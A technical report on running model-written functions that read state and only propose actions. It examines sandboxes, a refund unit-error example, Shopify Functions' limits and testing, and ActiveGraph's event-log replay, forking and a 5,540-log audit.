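# Running model-written code with read-only state and emit-only outputs, through the same interface in testing and in production

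## Code that may read state and only propose actions

Language models write program code, and other software now runs much of that code without a person reading it first. For example, a model might write the function that decides how much a shop refunds a customer, and the shop's software then calls that function every time a parcel comes back. A mistake in the function can damage anything the function is able to change.

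One way to limit the damage model-written code can do is to let a function read the system's state (its current data, such as orders and balances) but not change anything. The function can only return a list of proposed actions. A trusted program, the host, supplies the inputs, checks each proposal and carries out the ones it accepts. The host can also test the function on invented orders, then run it on real ones in production without changing its code. How well the test predicts the function's behavior in production depends on how closely the test inputs match the real ones.

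### Why software runs functions that a model wrote

The alternative to running model-written code is to ask the model each time, which is wasteful for routine work. *Auto* (2026), a paper on turning agents' behavior into ordinary programs, gives the example of an agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools) that sorts support tickets. The agent makes the same routing decision thousands of times a day, and its owner pays a large model to work out the answer from scratch every time.

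In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured what a company saves by having a model write code once instead of calling the model for every request. Most of them work at XY.AI Labs, a company with an interest in the result. They used 400 tasks in which software must pick the right function for a request and fill in its arguments. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill for model use, and running it took none. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens per request, so the two approaches had used the same number of tokens after about 17 requests. The median response time was 4.5 milliseconds with the generated code, down from about two seconds with direct calls. The generated code always gave identical outputs for identical inputs, compared with 95% of the time for direct calls.

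The functions in that system are short, 20 to 50 lines, and fit into templates that engineers have already tested. But on a second task, reading scanned invoices, code that used only fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, while the model got 80.0%. A hybrid, in which fixed code ran the procedure and called the model only to extract fields, also got 80.0%. Writing the function once therefore suits work whose rules somebody can state in advance, which often includes refund policies, discounts and ticket routing.

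Code has another advantage over a model's free-form answer because other programs can execute it, inspect it and keep it from one step to the next. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts these properties at the center of its survey. For example, an engineer can run a function on a thousand old orders before it handles a new one.

### Where the code runs, what it reads, what it causes

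An ordinary function has the rights of the program that calls it. If the shop's server can delete customer records, read the payment keys and open network connections, so can any function the server loads. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what unreviewed code can do on a developer's machine: delete a directory tree by accident, read the SSH key that logs the developer in to other computers, or contact an attacker's server. One careless line, or a library that the generated code imports, is enough to cause any of these.

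The usual remedy is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which code runs without reaching the rest of the system. In *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, Luis Cardoso counts at least four different boundaries that people call a sandbox. All four concern only where the code runs, not what it can read there or what it can cause elsewhere.

Engineers commonly run the code in one of five places. These differ mainly in what separates the code from the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and the network.

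- A process is an ordinary running program, to which the kernel can attach extra restrictions. Wang and Zheng's tool works this way and starts in about 6 milliseconds on their workstation.
- A container gives the code its own file tree but shares the host's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns. Wang and Zheng put its start-up time at about 300 milliseconds.
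- A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs a kernel of its own behind the processor's virtualization hardware. Wang and Zheng give about 100 milliseconds for a well-known one, Firecracker.
- A JavaScript isolate is a compartment with separate memory inside a JavaScript engine, the kind of program that runs scripts in a browser. Many isolates fit in one process, which makes them cheap, though their safety then rests on the engine's security record.
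- A WebAssembly module is a compact program in a portable binary format. It sees only its own block of memory and, as *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) explains, has no default access to the host's files, network connections or environment variables.

None of the five determines what the code can read. Cloudflare, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, warns customers about this in *Sandbox security*, using the example of a coding agent that copies a private repository. The customer's program puts an access token in the repository's web address, and the version-control tool Git saves that address in a configuration file. Even though the sandbox's isolation has not failed, any code inside it can then read the token, including code from a library that the agent installed only to run the tests.

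Isolated code can still affect things outside the sandbox, through an open network connection or, less obviously, through the result it returns. A function in a microVM with no network access can still empty the shop's account if it returns "refund every order" and the host carries that out. Cloudflare therefore tells developers to check sandbox output the same way they check user input.

### The pattern

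The design at issue here deals with reading and causing together, and leaves the engineer free to choose any of the five places. It treats the model-written function as a mapping from two inputs to a list:

f(view, event) → [action 1, action 2, … action n]

The view is a selection of the state that the function can inspect and cannot change. The event is whatever triggered the run, such as a returned parcel. Each action is a description of a change, written as data: a name like "refund", an order number, an amount. The list may be empty. The function holds no database connection, no network access and no files, so the list is its only effect on anything, and engineers call such output emit-only. The host's side of the work is a loop:

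1. An event arrives, and the host builds the view, putting in the records the function needs and leaving out the rest.
2. The host runs the function in its sandbox, under a limit on time and memory, and collects the list.
3. It checks every proposed action. Does an action of that name exist? Do the arguments have the right form, and do they refer to a real order? Do the shop's rules allow the change?
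4. It applies the actions that pass and refuses the others.
5. It records the event, the view, the proposals, its verdicts and the results.

Several systems from 2026 divide the work the same way, but the model proposes actions directly instead of through a function it wrote earlier. In the simulated world of *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026), everything the agents observe in a round comes from a frozen state. Each agent picks an action and a target from the options open to it, and the host checks the choice against the rules of the world before committing any outcome. The model's output cannot add new kinds of action. If an answer is invalid, the agent gets one chance to repair it before the host records the agent as idle.

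The recording step matters most for external effects, which are changes outside the system's own records, such as an email or a card payment, because a host can reverse an entry in its own database but cannot unsend an email. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), the host therefore writes each accepted proposal to a permanent log before releasing any external effects from a waiting area, so every external effect has a log entry. A refused proposal leaves only a note of its refusal. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) states the underlying principle as "proposals are not effects" and adds a check that the facts behind a proposal still hold when it arrives, since the state may have changed while the function ran.

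### How firmly "read-only" holds

A view can be read-only merely by convention. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools, lets a tool's author attach a label, readOnlyHint, to declare that the tool changes nothing. However, a server can claim this label and delete the user's files anyway, as the project's own blog points out (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The label is still useful between parties who trust each other, for instance to skip a confirmation box, but it offers no protection against a function that nobody has read.

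Giving the function a copy of the relevant records is a stronger protection, because any changes it makes to the copy are discarded with it. But the copy has to include everything the function could edit. In many languages, the quick way to copy a list of orders duplicates the list but not the orders in it, so a function that edits an order edits the original. The copy also doesn't reflect changes made to the records after the host creates it. And copying doesn't stop a function from changing the database if it can open the database on its own.

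With enforcement, a layer beneath the function blocks any forbidden write the code attempts. Wang and Zheng do this for files with Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel. The host lists the paths the code may read and the paths it may write, and the kernel denies everything else. For data in memory, a host gets much the same result by sending the view as bytes into a separate process or WebAssembly module. The function then works on a copy and has no address for the original.

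### A refund that passes every test

The following example is invented. A shop refunds half the price when a parcel arrives late, and a model writes the function:

```
function propose(view, event) {
  const paid = view.amountPaid;
  return [{ action: "refund", order: event.orderId, amount: paid / 2 }];
}
```

The engineers test the function on a view that stores a customer's payment in cents, as 8000. The function proposes a refund of 4000, which the host reads as cents, so the customer gets 40 dollars back. A hundred more test orders also pass. The engineers then connect the function to the live shop, where a different team built the view and stores the same payment in dollars, as 80.00. The same code now proposes 40, and the host, which still reads amounts as cents, refunds the customer 40 cents.

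Both conventions exist in real payment systems. Stripe's *Supported currencies* tells developers to give amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 1000 means 10 US dollars, but 10 means 10 yen because the yen has no cents. PayPal's sample code for refunds writes the amount as the text "25.00" next to the currency code USD. JavaScript will divide the text "80.00" by two and return 40, whereas Python would raise an error.

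The two runs of the refund function used the same names, including the amountPaid field in the view and the refund action in the host. But names are only part of the interface, which here means everything the function can observe or rely on, such as the shape of the data, units, errors and timing.

Errors and timing can cause problems too, just as units did. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe two common ones in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. Copies of a database lag behind the original, and a request can time out after its change has gone through. In the shop, a lagging copy could hide a refund that a clerk issued a minute earlier, and a host that retries after a time-out could pay the same refund twice. If the test view always answers at once and never fails, the engineers will see neither problem before launch.

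A timing mismatch alone has cost people money. On March 2, 2025, three borrowers' positions on the lending platform Morpho went into liquidation within five minutes, and about 14 ether was sold in total. According to a reply in the forum thread *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*, this happened because the updates for two related prices fell out of step, which briefly distorted the ratio between them.

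The emit-only design prevents the function from deleting the order, writing to the customer or sending the payment records to a stranger, however badly the model wrote it. An accepted refund can still do harm, and protection against that depends on the host's checks. Suppose the host refuses any refund larger than the original payment. If the unit error had gone the other way and the function had proposed 4,000 dollars on an 80-dollar order, that rule would have caught it. The rule lets the 40-cent refund through because it is smaller than the payment.

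A much larger error of the same kind hit Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, in February 2026. The code that was meant to supply its lending software with the dollar price of a token called cbETH gave the token's value in ether instead, about 1.12. The software treated this as $1.12, when the price should have been roughly $2,200. A human contributor had written the code together with the model Claude Opus 4.6. *DeFi, meet Claude*, published by Protos, reports that borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH of collateral and the service was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. In the same article, Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy said that an automated test catches such errors whoever writes the code, and that this code had no test for whether the price was sane. The faulty code caused these losses without moving any money itself, because the lending software acted on the price it supplied.

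Trooskens and colleagues compare each generated function's output with stored correct answers, and in their trial this caught 16 functions that ran without error but returned wrong values. The refund function would pass because its output in testing matches the stored answer of 4000. A check in the live host is more likely to catch the error. The host could compare each proposal with half the payment in its own ledger, find 40 instead of 4000, and reject the proposal. But if the check reads the same live view as the function, it will compare 40 with half of 80.00 and approve the refund.

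## How Shopify Functions return changes for the checkout to apply

In the refund example, two teams built different views of the same order. Shopify, which hosts online shops for other businesses, builds the view itself for Shopify Functions, in both test shops and live shops. These Functions are small programs that outside developers write to change how a shop's checkout works. For example, a merchant might want a discount on the most expensive line in the cart, which Shopify doesn't offer on its own.

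Developers used to supply such features only from their own web servers, which Shopify contacted over the network. In an early engineering post, Shopify explained that network delays ruled this out for time-sensitive steps, and that many developers couldn't run a service at Shopify's scale. Shopify therefore moved the code onto its own machines as WebAssembly modules. In a test at 100,000 runs a minute, using a trivial rule that capped the number of items in a cart, 99% of calls finished within about 4 milliseconds.

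According to the same post, "you cannot express anything malicious in Wasm" (WebAssembly). That is fair as a claim about the server's files and memory, but code in any sandbox can still return malicious results.

### One call, from query to discount

Shopify's *Function APIs*, the current reference for developers, describes a call that goes as follows:

1. The developer writes an input query in GraphQL, a language for requesting named fields from a larger body of data, and deploys it with the code.
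2. When a customer's cart reaches the step that the function customizes, Shopify runs the query and passes the result to the function as JSON, a text format for structured data.
3. The function returns a JSON object with an ordered list of operations, which are proposed actions in the sense used above.
4. Shopify processes the operations and shows the customer the result.

The example in Shopify's *Build a Discount Function* takes 20% off one line of the cart and 10% off the whole order. Its query asks for very little:

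```
query Input {
  cart {
    lines {
      id
      cost { subtotalAmount { amount } }
    }
  }
  discount { discountClasses }
}
```

The last field tells the function which kinds of discount the merchant has switched on. Suppose a customer has two mugs in the cart for 30.00 in total and a coat for 120.00. The function would receive this (the cart is invented and the identifiers are shortened):

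```
{
  "cart": { "lines": [
    { "id": "CartLine/1",
      "cost": { "subtotalAmount": { "amount": "30.00" } } },
    { "id": "CartLine/2",
      "cost": { "subtotalAmount": { "amount": "120.00" } } }
  ] },
  "discount": { "discountClasses": ["PRODUCT", "ORDER"] }
}
```

The code finds the line with the highest subtotal and returns two operations:

```
{
  "operations": [
    { "orderDiscountsAdd": {
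        "selectionStrategy": "FIRST",
        "candidates": [ {
          "message": "10% OFF ORDER",
          "targets": [ { "orderSubtotal": { "excludedCartLineIds": [] } } ],
          "value": { "percentage": { "value": "10.0" } }
        } ] } },
    { "productDiscountsAdd": {
        "selectionStrategy": "FIRST",
        "candidates": [ {
          "message": "20% OFF PRODUCT",
          "targets": [ { "cartLine": { "id": "CartLine/2" } } ],
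          "value": { "percentage": { "value": "20.0" } }
        } ] } }
  ]
}
```

The function returns a line and a percentage, and Shopify calculates the discount amount. The function can't charge a card or change the stock count, because the discount interface has no operation for either. It receives only the data its query requests. A line of ten mugs at 15.00 each would rank above the coat, because the query requests each line's subtotal and not the price of one item.

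The JSON above slightly simplifies how Shopify and the module exchange data. According to Shopify's *WebAssembly for Functions*, a module now reads its input field by field through functions that Shopify provides and builds its output through others, so it doesn't need its own JSON parser. The module still has no function that writes to the cart.

A store can have up to 25 discount functions active. Shopify's *Discount Function API* explains that they all run at the same time, without information about each other. Shopify uses rules set on the discounts to decide which ones may combine. If a function fails, as the tutorial's function does with an error when the cart is empty, Shopify throws away its output and lets the checkout continue without the discount.

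Shopify mostly checks the form of the output. The full list of errors in Shopify's *Monitoring and handling errors in production* covers crashes, exceeded limits, and invalid data or settings. It doesn't cover a discount of 90% where the merchant wanted 9%. It is also easy to make a discount too small, because 20.0 means 20 percent. Code that returned 0.2 for "a fifth" would produce a valid operation with a discount of only 0.2 percent.

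The April 2026 version of Shopify's *Function APIs* places discounts early in the checkout and validation functions last, after delivery and payment options. A merchant could therefore add their own check, a validation function that refuses any checkout whose total has fallen suspiciously low.

### What the limits are for

The current limits are tight because these functions run while a customer waits to pay. One checkout request can involve several functions, and each adds to the delay, as Shopify notes in its advice on choosing a language.

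| What Shopify limits | Current limit |
|---|---|
| Instructions per run | 11 million, for carts of up to 200 lines |
| Input | 128 kB, for carts of up to 200 lines |
| Output | 40 kB, for carts of up to 200 lines |
| Compiled module | 256 KiB |
| Working memory | 10 MiB |
| Input query | 3,000 bytes and a cost score of 30 |

For carts with more than 200 lines, the first three limits rise in proportion to the number of lines.

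Developers can test before launch whether a function is within the speed limit by counting its instructions, because the count doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. In 2023 the limit was 5 milliseconds, and Shopify acknowledged in an engineering post that the same machine could take different times to run the same function, depending on how busy it was. Developers therefore couldn't tell from a test on their laptops whether a function was fast enough.

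The output limit was 20 kB in the April 2026 version and is now 40 kB. Shopify warns that this is still too small for changing the price of every line in a cart.

The cost score limits how much a query can request, and Shopify calculates it from the query's text before the function runs. Most ordinary fields add 1 to the score. Checking whether a customer has a certain tag adds 3, and so does reading a metafield, which is a custom field that an app or merchant attaches to a product, customer or other record. By these rules, the tutorial's query scores 3 out of a maximum of 30.

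The query also helps reviewers, because the function receives only the fields that the query names. Someone who can't read Rust, the language Shopify recommends, can still read ten lines of query and know all the data the function will receive. This is very useful when a model wrote the Rust. But whoever writes the function also writes the query, so the query may request more data than the function needs.

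Functions have no clock and no source of random numbers, so the same input always produces the same output. A developer can therefore take the input from a failed run and reproduce the failure. But a function can't look up the time to see whether a sale has begun. In the tutorial, the start date is a setting on the discount, outside the function.

Functions also can't open network connections, so a slow outside server can't hold up a function while it runs, and the code can't directly send a customer's address to anyone else.

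### Getting data from outside the shop

Some discounts depend on data that Shopify doesn't store, such as whether a code is valid in another company's loyalty program. The simplest solution is to copy the data into a metafield before the customer reaches the checkout. The function then reads it through the input query like any other field.

When the data can't be prepared in advance, some merchants can use a second piece of code called a fetch target, which Shopify describes in its guide to network access. The fetch target receives its own input and returns a description of an HTTP request. Shopify sends the request and adds the response to the input of the main function, which then returns its operations as usual. Neither piece of code accesses the network, because the fetch target only proposes the request.

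Shopify also handles most of what can go wrong on the way. Shopify's *About performance and resilience* gives these rules:

- The developer sets a timeout of between 100 and 2,000 milliseconds.
- Shopify retries after a network failure, and reports a lasting failure to the main function as an error code in its input. The function can then fall back on a default.
- The response, including its headers, can't exceed 100 KB.
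- Shopify may reuse a successful response for up to 300 seconds when the same store makes an identical request, even if the outside server asks it not to.

The last rule means the function may use outdated data. If the loyalty program cancels a code, the shop could keep accepting it for up to five minutes.

A fetch can also send data to an outside server. Shopify's example puts the buyer's latitude and longitude in the request's web address to find nearby pickup points. Shopify advises developers to leave out customer details they don't need, but the fetch code determines what the request includes. Restricted access limits the exposure. For discounts, Shopify has to enable the feature, and it does so only for custom apps on its enterprise plan.

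### Testing a function on recorded inputs

Developers first try a function on a development store, a test shop on Shopify's platform. The developer fills the cart by hand, and Shopify runs the query and calls the function as it would for a real customer. A command-line tool saves the input and output of every run.

The tool can also run the function on the developer's own machine. According to Shopify's testing guide, it can "mimic production execution" of the compiled WebAssembly module, and it measures the run against the limits. This doesn't guarantee that the run is identical to one in production, but it is closer than an ordinary unit test, which runs the code outside WebAssembly and can in rare cases give a different result.

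Since the feature's general release in August 2024 (Shopify, 2024), developers have been able to use a replay command to run changed code on a recorded input. The command works only with recordings from a development store. To repeat a run from a real shop, the developer copies the run's input from Shopify's online dashboard and gives it to a separate command that accepts any JSON. The dashboard hides the details of a run if the app lacks permission to access the data the query reads. A developer can also save a recorded input with the expected output as a permanent test.

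Recorded inputs protect against the unit error in the refund example because Shopify produced them with the function's own query. A developer who types an input by hand can still make that error. Shopify's test package checks handwritten inputs against the published data format, but it would accept 8000 in place of 80.00 because both are valid amounts.

Replay reruns the function but not the checkout's handling of its output. One developer's discount appeared in the shop's list of discounts but never reached the cart. According to a reply in the forum thread *How to create Shopify Functions for Custom Manual Discounts*, the function had probably returned its discounts in an older format, in which the new interface found no operations. The discount would have looked sensible to someone reading only the function's output. Replay also can't show how Shopify will combine a discount with others,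 or the customer's final price.

Recordings can also go out of date. If the developer adds a field to the query, old recordings won't contain it. Shopify releases new versions of the interface every quarter and eventually stops supporting old ones. It then removes functions that still use them from merchants' stores, so a function that passes every replay can later stop working even if nobody has changed its code.

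Development stores may differ from live ones too. Shopify doesn't pass a function any metafield value larger than 10,000 bytes. In the forum thread *Is there a limit to the length of the metafield in shopify*, one user who hit this limit could not reproduce it on a development store, where large values seemed to work. This is a single, unexplained report, but it describes the failure that matters most here, in which a function receives data in testing that it doesn't receive in production.

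Outside data is the hardest part to test. In *Testing network fetch on shopify functions*, arvin reported that the fetch result came back empty, and learned from a reply that the feature runs only on approved shops and not locally. Shopify's *Build a Discount Function that has network access* replaces the outside system with a mock server that returns prepared answers. Replaying a run that used a fetch has a similar weakness, because the recorded input includes the old response. The replay shows what the function does with that response, but not how the outside server would answer today.

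### Functions that a model writes

Shopify designed this system for human developers, but it now encourages them to use models. In May 2025, Shopify (2025) announced that its assistant could write the input query, the function's code in Rust and the expected output from a description of the goal. However, a model that misunderstands the goal may write the same mistake into both the code and the expected output used to test it.

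Shopify also publishes a toolkit that gives coding agents its documentation and checks their code against its data formats. In an example about updating older extensions, Shopify says the toolkit "doesn't remove the need to review and test the result". Shopify has since replaced an earlier set of instructions for agents, but they are still available in skills.sh's *shopify-functions*. Under those instructions, the agent had to validate a function before handing it over, with at most three retries, and could not deploy anything. The instructions also explained how to run the function on a sample input.

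The instructions left that last step to a person, and Shopify's rules for public apps are consistent with that. Its App Store doesn't permit apps that provide "dynamic editing and execution of function code", which appears to rule out an app in which a model rewrites a merchant's discount while customers are shopping. To change the code, the developer has to release a new version of the app, which may take several minutes to reach stores.

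## How ActiveGraph components read a graph and emit events

A Shopify Function's part in the checkout ends when it returns its operations. Other jobs need functions that respond to each other's results, such as one that researches a company and one that writes a memo after the research has finished. Yohei Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source Python runtime (a program that runs other code) for such functions. The functions all read the same state instead of calling each other, and ActiveGraph records every change they make to that state as a new event, which can trigger further functions.

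### A graph computed from a log

ActiveGraph keeps its events in an append-only log, meaning that it adds new events at the end and never edits old ones. It computes the current state by starting with an empty state and applying each event in order, which programmers call folding:

state = fold(evolve, S₀, log)

Here S₀ is the empty state, and the function evolve takes a state and one event and returns the next state. For example, if a bank account's log contains a payment of 80 dollars and then a refund of 40, folding it gives a balance of 80 after one event and 40 after two. The same log always produces the same state, as long as evolve uses only its two inputs.

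ActiveGraph stores its state as a graph of objects, such as companies, questions and claims, and relations between them, such as the link from a claim to its evidence. Its components are functions that Nakajima calls behaviors. Each behavior subscribes to a type of event and can add a condition about the graph, for instance that a new claim must contradict an existing one. When a matching event arrives, ActiveGraph calls the behavior with the event and a view of the graph. The behavior can create or change objects and call a model or a tool.

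A complete log allows an interrupted run to resume. In *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)* (2026), a write-up of one of his talks, Nakajima recalls a test of 500 questions that lost access to the model at around question 350. After he replaced the access key, the run continued from about question 353 instead of starting again. However, ActiveGraph has to go through the whole log to rebuild a run, even if the log has a million events.

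### From a goal to a claim

ActiveGraph comes with a demonstration that researches three companies for an investor. It uses recorded responses from models and tools, so it runs offline in under 30 seconds and produces the same log every time. The log has 671 events, including records of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Folding the log gives 93 objects, including 24 questions, 25 claims and three memos.

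The paper prints six of the first seven events, here in shortened form:

| Event | Type | Caused by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| evt_001 | pack.loaded | – | Object types and behaviors for investment research |
| evt_002 | goal.created | – | The user's goal, "Diligence: Northwind Robotics" |
| evt_003 | behavior.started | evt_002 | company_planner |
| evt_004 | object.created | evt_002 | company#1, Northwind Robotics |
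| evt_005 | behavior.completed | evt_002 | company_planner |
| evt_007 | llm.requested | evt_004 | Request by question_generator for a list of questions |

The question_generator behavior reacts to new companies, so it runs after evt_004 creates one. No code schedules it to run after company_planner. It calls a model to write research questions, and another behavior, document_researcher, searches a set of documents for answers.

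One of the resulting claims is that Northwind's third-quarter revenue grew 28% in a year, to $42 million. The claim's record lists the behavior that created it, the event that triggered that behavior and the model request that produced the text. Relations link the claim to its question, its source document and its evidence. A reader of the memo can therefore trace the revenue figure back to the user's goal. The trace helps find the source of an error, but a wrong claim would have an equally complete trace.

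### Behaviors are ordinary Python

The following behavior is invented, but it uses the same methods as the examples on Active Graph's page in the Python package index:

```
@behavior(name="late_refund", on=["parcel.late"])
def late_refund(event, graph, ctx):
    graph.add_object("refund_proposal", {
        "order": event.payload["order_id"],
        "amount": event.payload["amount_paid"] / 2,
    })
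```

When code calls add_object, ActiveGraph writes an object.created event to the log and updates the graph from that event, although the call looks like a direct change to the graph. In the talk, Nakajima says code may query the graph but must emit an event to change it, because a replay can't reconstruct a change that is missing from the log.

The emit-only rule covers only what a behavior does through ActiveGraph. The function above could also import Python's email library and email the customer, and the log would contain no event for it. Authors agree to follow the rule, but ActiveGraph doesn't isolate their code the way WebAssembly isolates a Shopify Function. An engineer who doesn't trust a behavior also has to run it in a sandbox.

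This matters more if a model writes the behaviors. In the talk, Nakajima says that combining ActiveGraph's modules by hand is unintuitive, but AI coding tools do it well.

yoagent-state's *ActiveGraph-Inspired Runtime*, a similar system in the programming language Rust, is closer to the pattern of a function that returns a list. Its behaviors return the operations they want and don't touch the graph. But a Rust function can also open files and network connections, so the form of its output doesn't confine it either.

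ActiveGraph lets the host check sensitive changes. A behavior can submit a change as a proposed patch, and a policy determines what has to happen before the patch takes effect. Nakajima gives examples of policies that accept a new source article automatically, ask a person to approve an edited prompt, or compare a changed fact with existing ones. But a behavior makes tool calls while it is still running, so if it calls a tool that sends an email, the email goes out at once and the log can only record that it was sent.

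### The determinism contract

Folding a log doesn't run any behaviors. To check that the behaviors would produce the same log again, ActiveGraph has to run them again, and this works only if they give the same output for the same input. Nakajima therefore sets a determinism contract for authors:

- A behavior must not read the clock, draw random numbers or create unique identifiers on its own. It takes the time from the event and gets identifiers from the runtime.
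- It must not read or send outside data except through ActiveGraph's own model and tool calls.
- It must not depend on global data that changes from one call to the next.

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so ActiveGraph records their responses. It stores each one under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request, including the prompt, the model's name and the available tools. When a behavior makes the same request during a replay, ActiveGraph uses the hash to find and return the recorded response, so the replay reproduces the first run exactly.

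ActiveGraph doesn't check the contract in advance. Of its two replay modes, only strict mode can reveal a violation, because it runs the behaviors again and compares each new event with the recorded one. Permissive mode, the default for loading a run, takes the events from the log instead.

Suppose a behavior gives 20% off until midnight and reads the computer's clock to check whether the sale is still on. It first runs at 11:50 p.m. and creates a discount of 20. Permissive replay the next morning restores that discount without an error. Strict replay runs the behavior again, gets a discount of 0, and stops with an error that identifies the event where the runs differ. The developer can fix the behavior by using the time stored in the triggering event.

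A run can pass strict replay even if a behavior broke the contract, though Nakajima describes a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. A strict replay at 11:55 p.m. would have passed because the clock would have led to the same discount. A behavior that emails a customer through Python's own library would also pass, since neither run has an event for the email, and the replay would send the email a second time.

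### Forking a run

A fork starts with a copy of the parent's log up to and including a chosen event. ActiveGraph rebuilds the graph from this copy and reuses the recorded results of earlier model and tool calls instead of repeating the calls. After the chosen event, the fork runs live and writes to its own log. In Nakajima's example, someone who changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run pays only for the calls from step 150 onward. If a prompt changes, the request's hash no longer matches a recording, so ActiveGraph makes a new call.

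A fork is a good place to try a behavior because the graph, the event format and the available methods are the same as in the parent. Its tools are also the same unless someone replaces them, so calling a live email tool from a fork sends a real email. The package's own tests avoid live calls by using recorded models and tools, and an engineer can do the same in a fork.

When the fork has finished, ActiveGraph can list the objects, relations and patches that differ between the two runs, and the parent remains unchanged. Nakajima recommends forks for branches that may diverge permanently, and the paper describes no operation that merges a fork's log into the parent's. To promote a successful change, the engineer has to make it again in the parent, where it becomes a new event. Nakajima's *Regimes* (2026), a system built on ActiveGraph that tests model-written repairs, also records each promotion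 as an event.

### A formal model of behaviors

Three months after introducing ActiveGraph, Nakajima published a paper on which of its promises hold and under what conditions. For *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), he wrote a small model of such a runtime in the programming language F#. The main parts of a behavior in this model are two functions:

trigger(state, event) → yes or no

fire(state, event) → [action 1, action 2, … action n]

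The host calls `trigger` to find out whether an event concerns the behavior, and `fire` to get the behavior's proposed actions. Apart from the names, `fire` is the function `f(view, event)` from the start of this report. An action can add a fact or a signal to the log, or request an external effect such as a payment.

A behavior can't record that a payment succeeded. A separate part of the host, the interpreter, carries out the payment request and records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If a refund request times out, the interpreter records the outcome as unknown, and someone can ask the payment service what happened. If behaviors could record outcomes, a carelessly written one might mark the refund as paid as soon as it made the request, and another might then notify the customer that the money was on its way.

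The host in the model keeps a queue of events. It takes an event from the queue, applies it to the state, and works out which behaviors the event triggers. It then runs those behaviors one at a time and adds their output to the queue. A run ends when no work is left, or pauses if it is waiting for the outcome of an external effect.

Some runs would never end on their own. In Nakajima's example, a behavior reacts to a signal called loop by emitting the same signal. He tried every limit from 1 to 100 steps, and the run always reached the limit. ActiveGraph stops such runs with a budget for each run, which caps the number of events, the time and the cost, among other things.

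### When the order changes the result

Even when a run ends, its result can depend on the order in which the host handles events and behaviors. For example, if two behaviors react to the same event and one sets a value to 1 while the other sets it to 2, the final value is the one the host applies last.

One remedy is to have each behavior declare what it writes and to reject any two that write the same thing. This works for behaviors that don't read or trigger each other's output, but Nakajima gives a counterexample showing that it fails in general. In it, an event called start triggers two behaviors that write no facts. One emits the signal left-ready and the other emits right-ready. A third behavior, the observer, reacts to left-ready by writing 1 if right-ready is in the state and 0 if it isn't.

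| | If left-ready comes first | If right-ready comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host applies left-ready, which triggers the observer | The host applies right-ready |
| 2 | The observer doesn't find right-ready and writes 0 | The host applies left-ready, which triggers the observer |
| 3 | The host applies right-ready, too late to matter | The observer finds right-ready and writes 1 |

The order in which the host applies signals can change the result even when no declared writes overlap. In a shop, a returned parcel might trigger one behavior that signals "inspected" and another that signals "suspected fraud". A third behavior, the observer, is the only one that writes a fact. It waits for the inspection signal, then proposes a refund unless it finds a fraud signal. If the host applies the inspection signal first, the customer gets the refund despite the suspected fraud.

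A check that caught this would have to consider at least what each behavior reads and writes, which events it emits and which events trigger it. Nakajima doesn't offer a general rule that guarantees the same result in every order.

In practice, ActiveGraph handles events first in, first out, and runs the behaviors for each event in the order the program registered them. This fixed order means a test gives the same result each time, which makes debugging easier but can hide a dependence on the order. The shop's refund test could pass for months and then fail after an upgrade that runs behaviors in parallel or stores relations in a different database.

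The order of events would be even harder to control if several programs wrote to one log, and *The Log is the Agent* does not solve this problem. *L3M* (2026), another agent runtime built on a log, avoids it by letting only one component append events, and all the other components send their signals to that one.

The F# model also differs from ActiveGraph. In the model, all behaviors that react to the same event read the same state. ActiveGraph builds a new view for each behavior, so a later behavior can read changes an earlier one just made. Testing behaviors in the model could therefore miss an ordering problem that occurs in the real runtime. Nakajima points out this difference and says that without a full list of the behaviors in production use, he can't tell whether it has affected any results.

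### The audit of 5,540 logs

The same paper tests the fork rules on 5,540 public logs from Synthetic Players, an archive of experimental ActiveGraph runs. Nakajima built the runtime he was auditing. He reports several results that count against his earlier claims, but all the data come from ActiveGraph and related software, so the results may not apply to other systems.

A fork can cut a log before the first event or after any event, so a log of n events has n + 1 possible cuts. Together, the logs contain 311,756 events and have 317,296 possible cuts. For each cut, Nakajima's program worked out whether a host could rebuild the state and whether a fork could safely continue from there.

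| At this cut, can a host … | Yes | Only if it reuses a recorded result | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| rebuild the state? | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| continue the run? | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |

The first row was expected, because folding the same events with the same function always gives the same state. The paper treats this case as trivial.

Each of the 36,251 unsafe cuts falls right after a model request, so the log up to the cut contains the request but not its response. A fork that starts there has no record of whether the model answered, failed or was still working. Every request in the logs accounts for exactly one such cut. In 36,227 cases the next event is the response, and in the other 24 the run failed right after the request.

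At another 120,969 cuts, the copied part of the log contains at least one finished model call. Continuing is safe if the fork uses the recorded response. Calling the model again would incur its cost twice and might produce a different answer, which could contradict later events in the copied log.

The 160,076 cuts with no conditions are easy cases because each one comes before its run's first model request or belongs to one of the 617 runs that made none. These figures depend on Nakajima's list of event types that count as external. If an event type missing from the list involved a call to an outside service, the audit would have classified some unsafe cuts as safe.

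The logs alone don't contain enough evidence to justify rerunning the code from recorded results. All 5,540 logs received the lowest of the paper's five grades, which permits only inspection. A separate program verifies 4,919 of the runs, but the archive stores that verification outside the individual logs, so a host reading one log wouldn't find it.

The archive also contains 121 forks that ActiveGraph made. Nakajima compared the 16,625 events copied into these forks with the originals and found no differences in fields including content, cause and time. This is good evidence that ActiveGraph copies logs correctly. But none of the copied parts contained a model call or any other external request, so these forks never had to reuse a recorded result.

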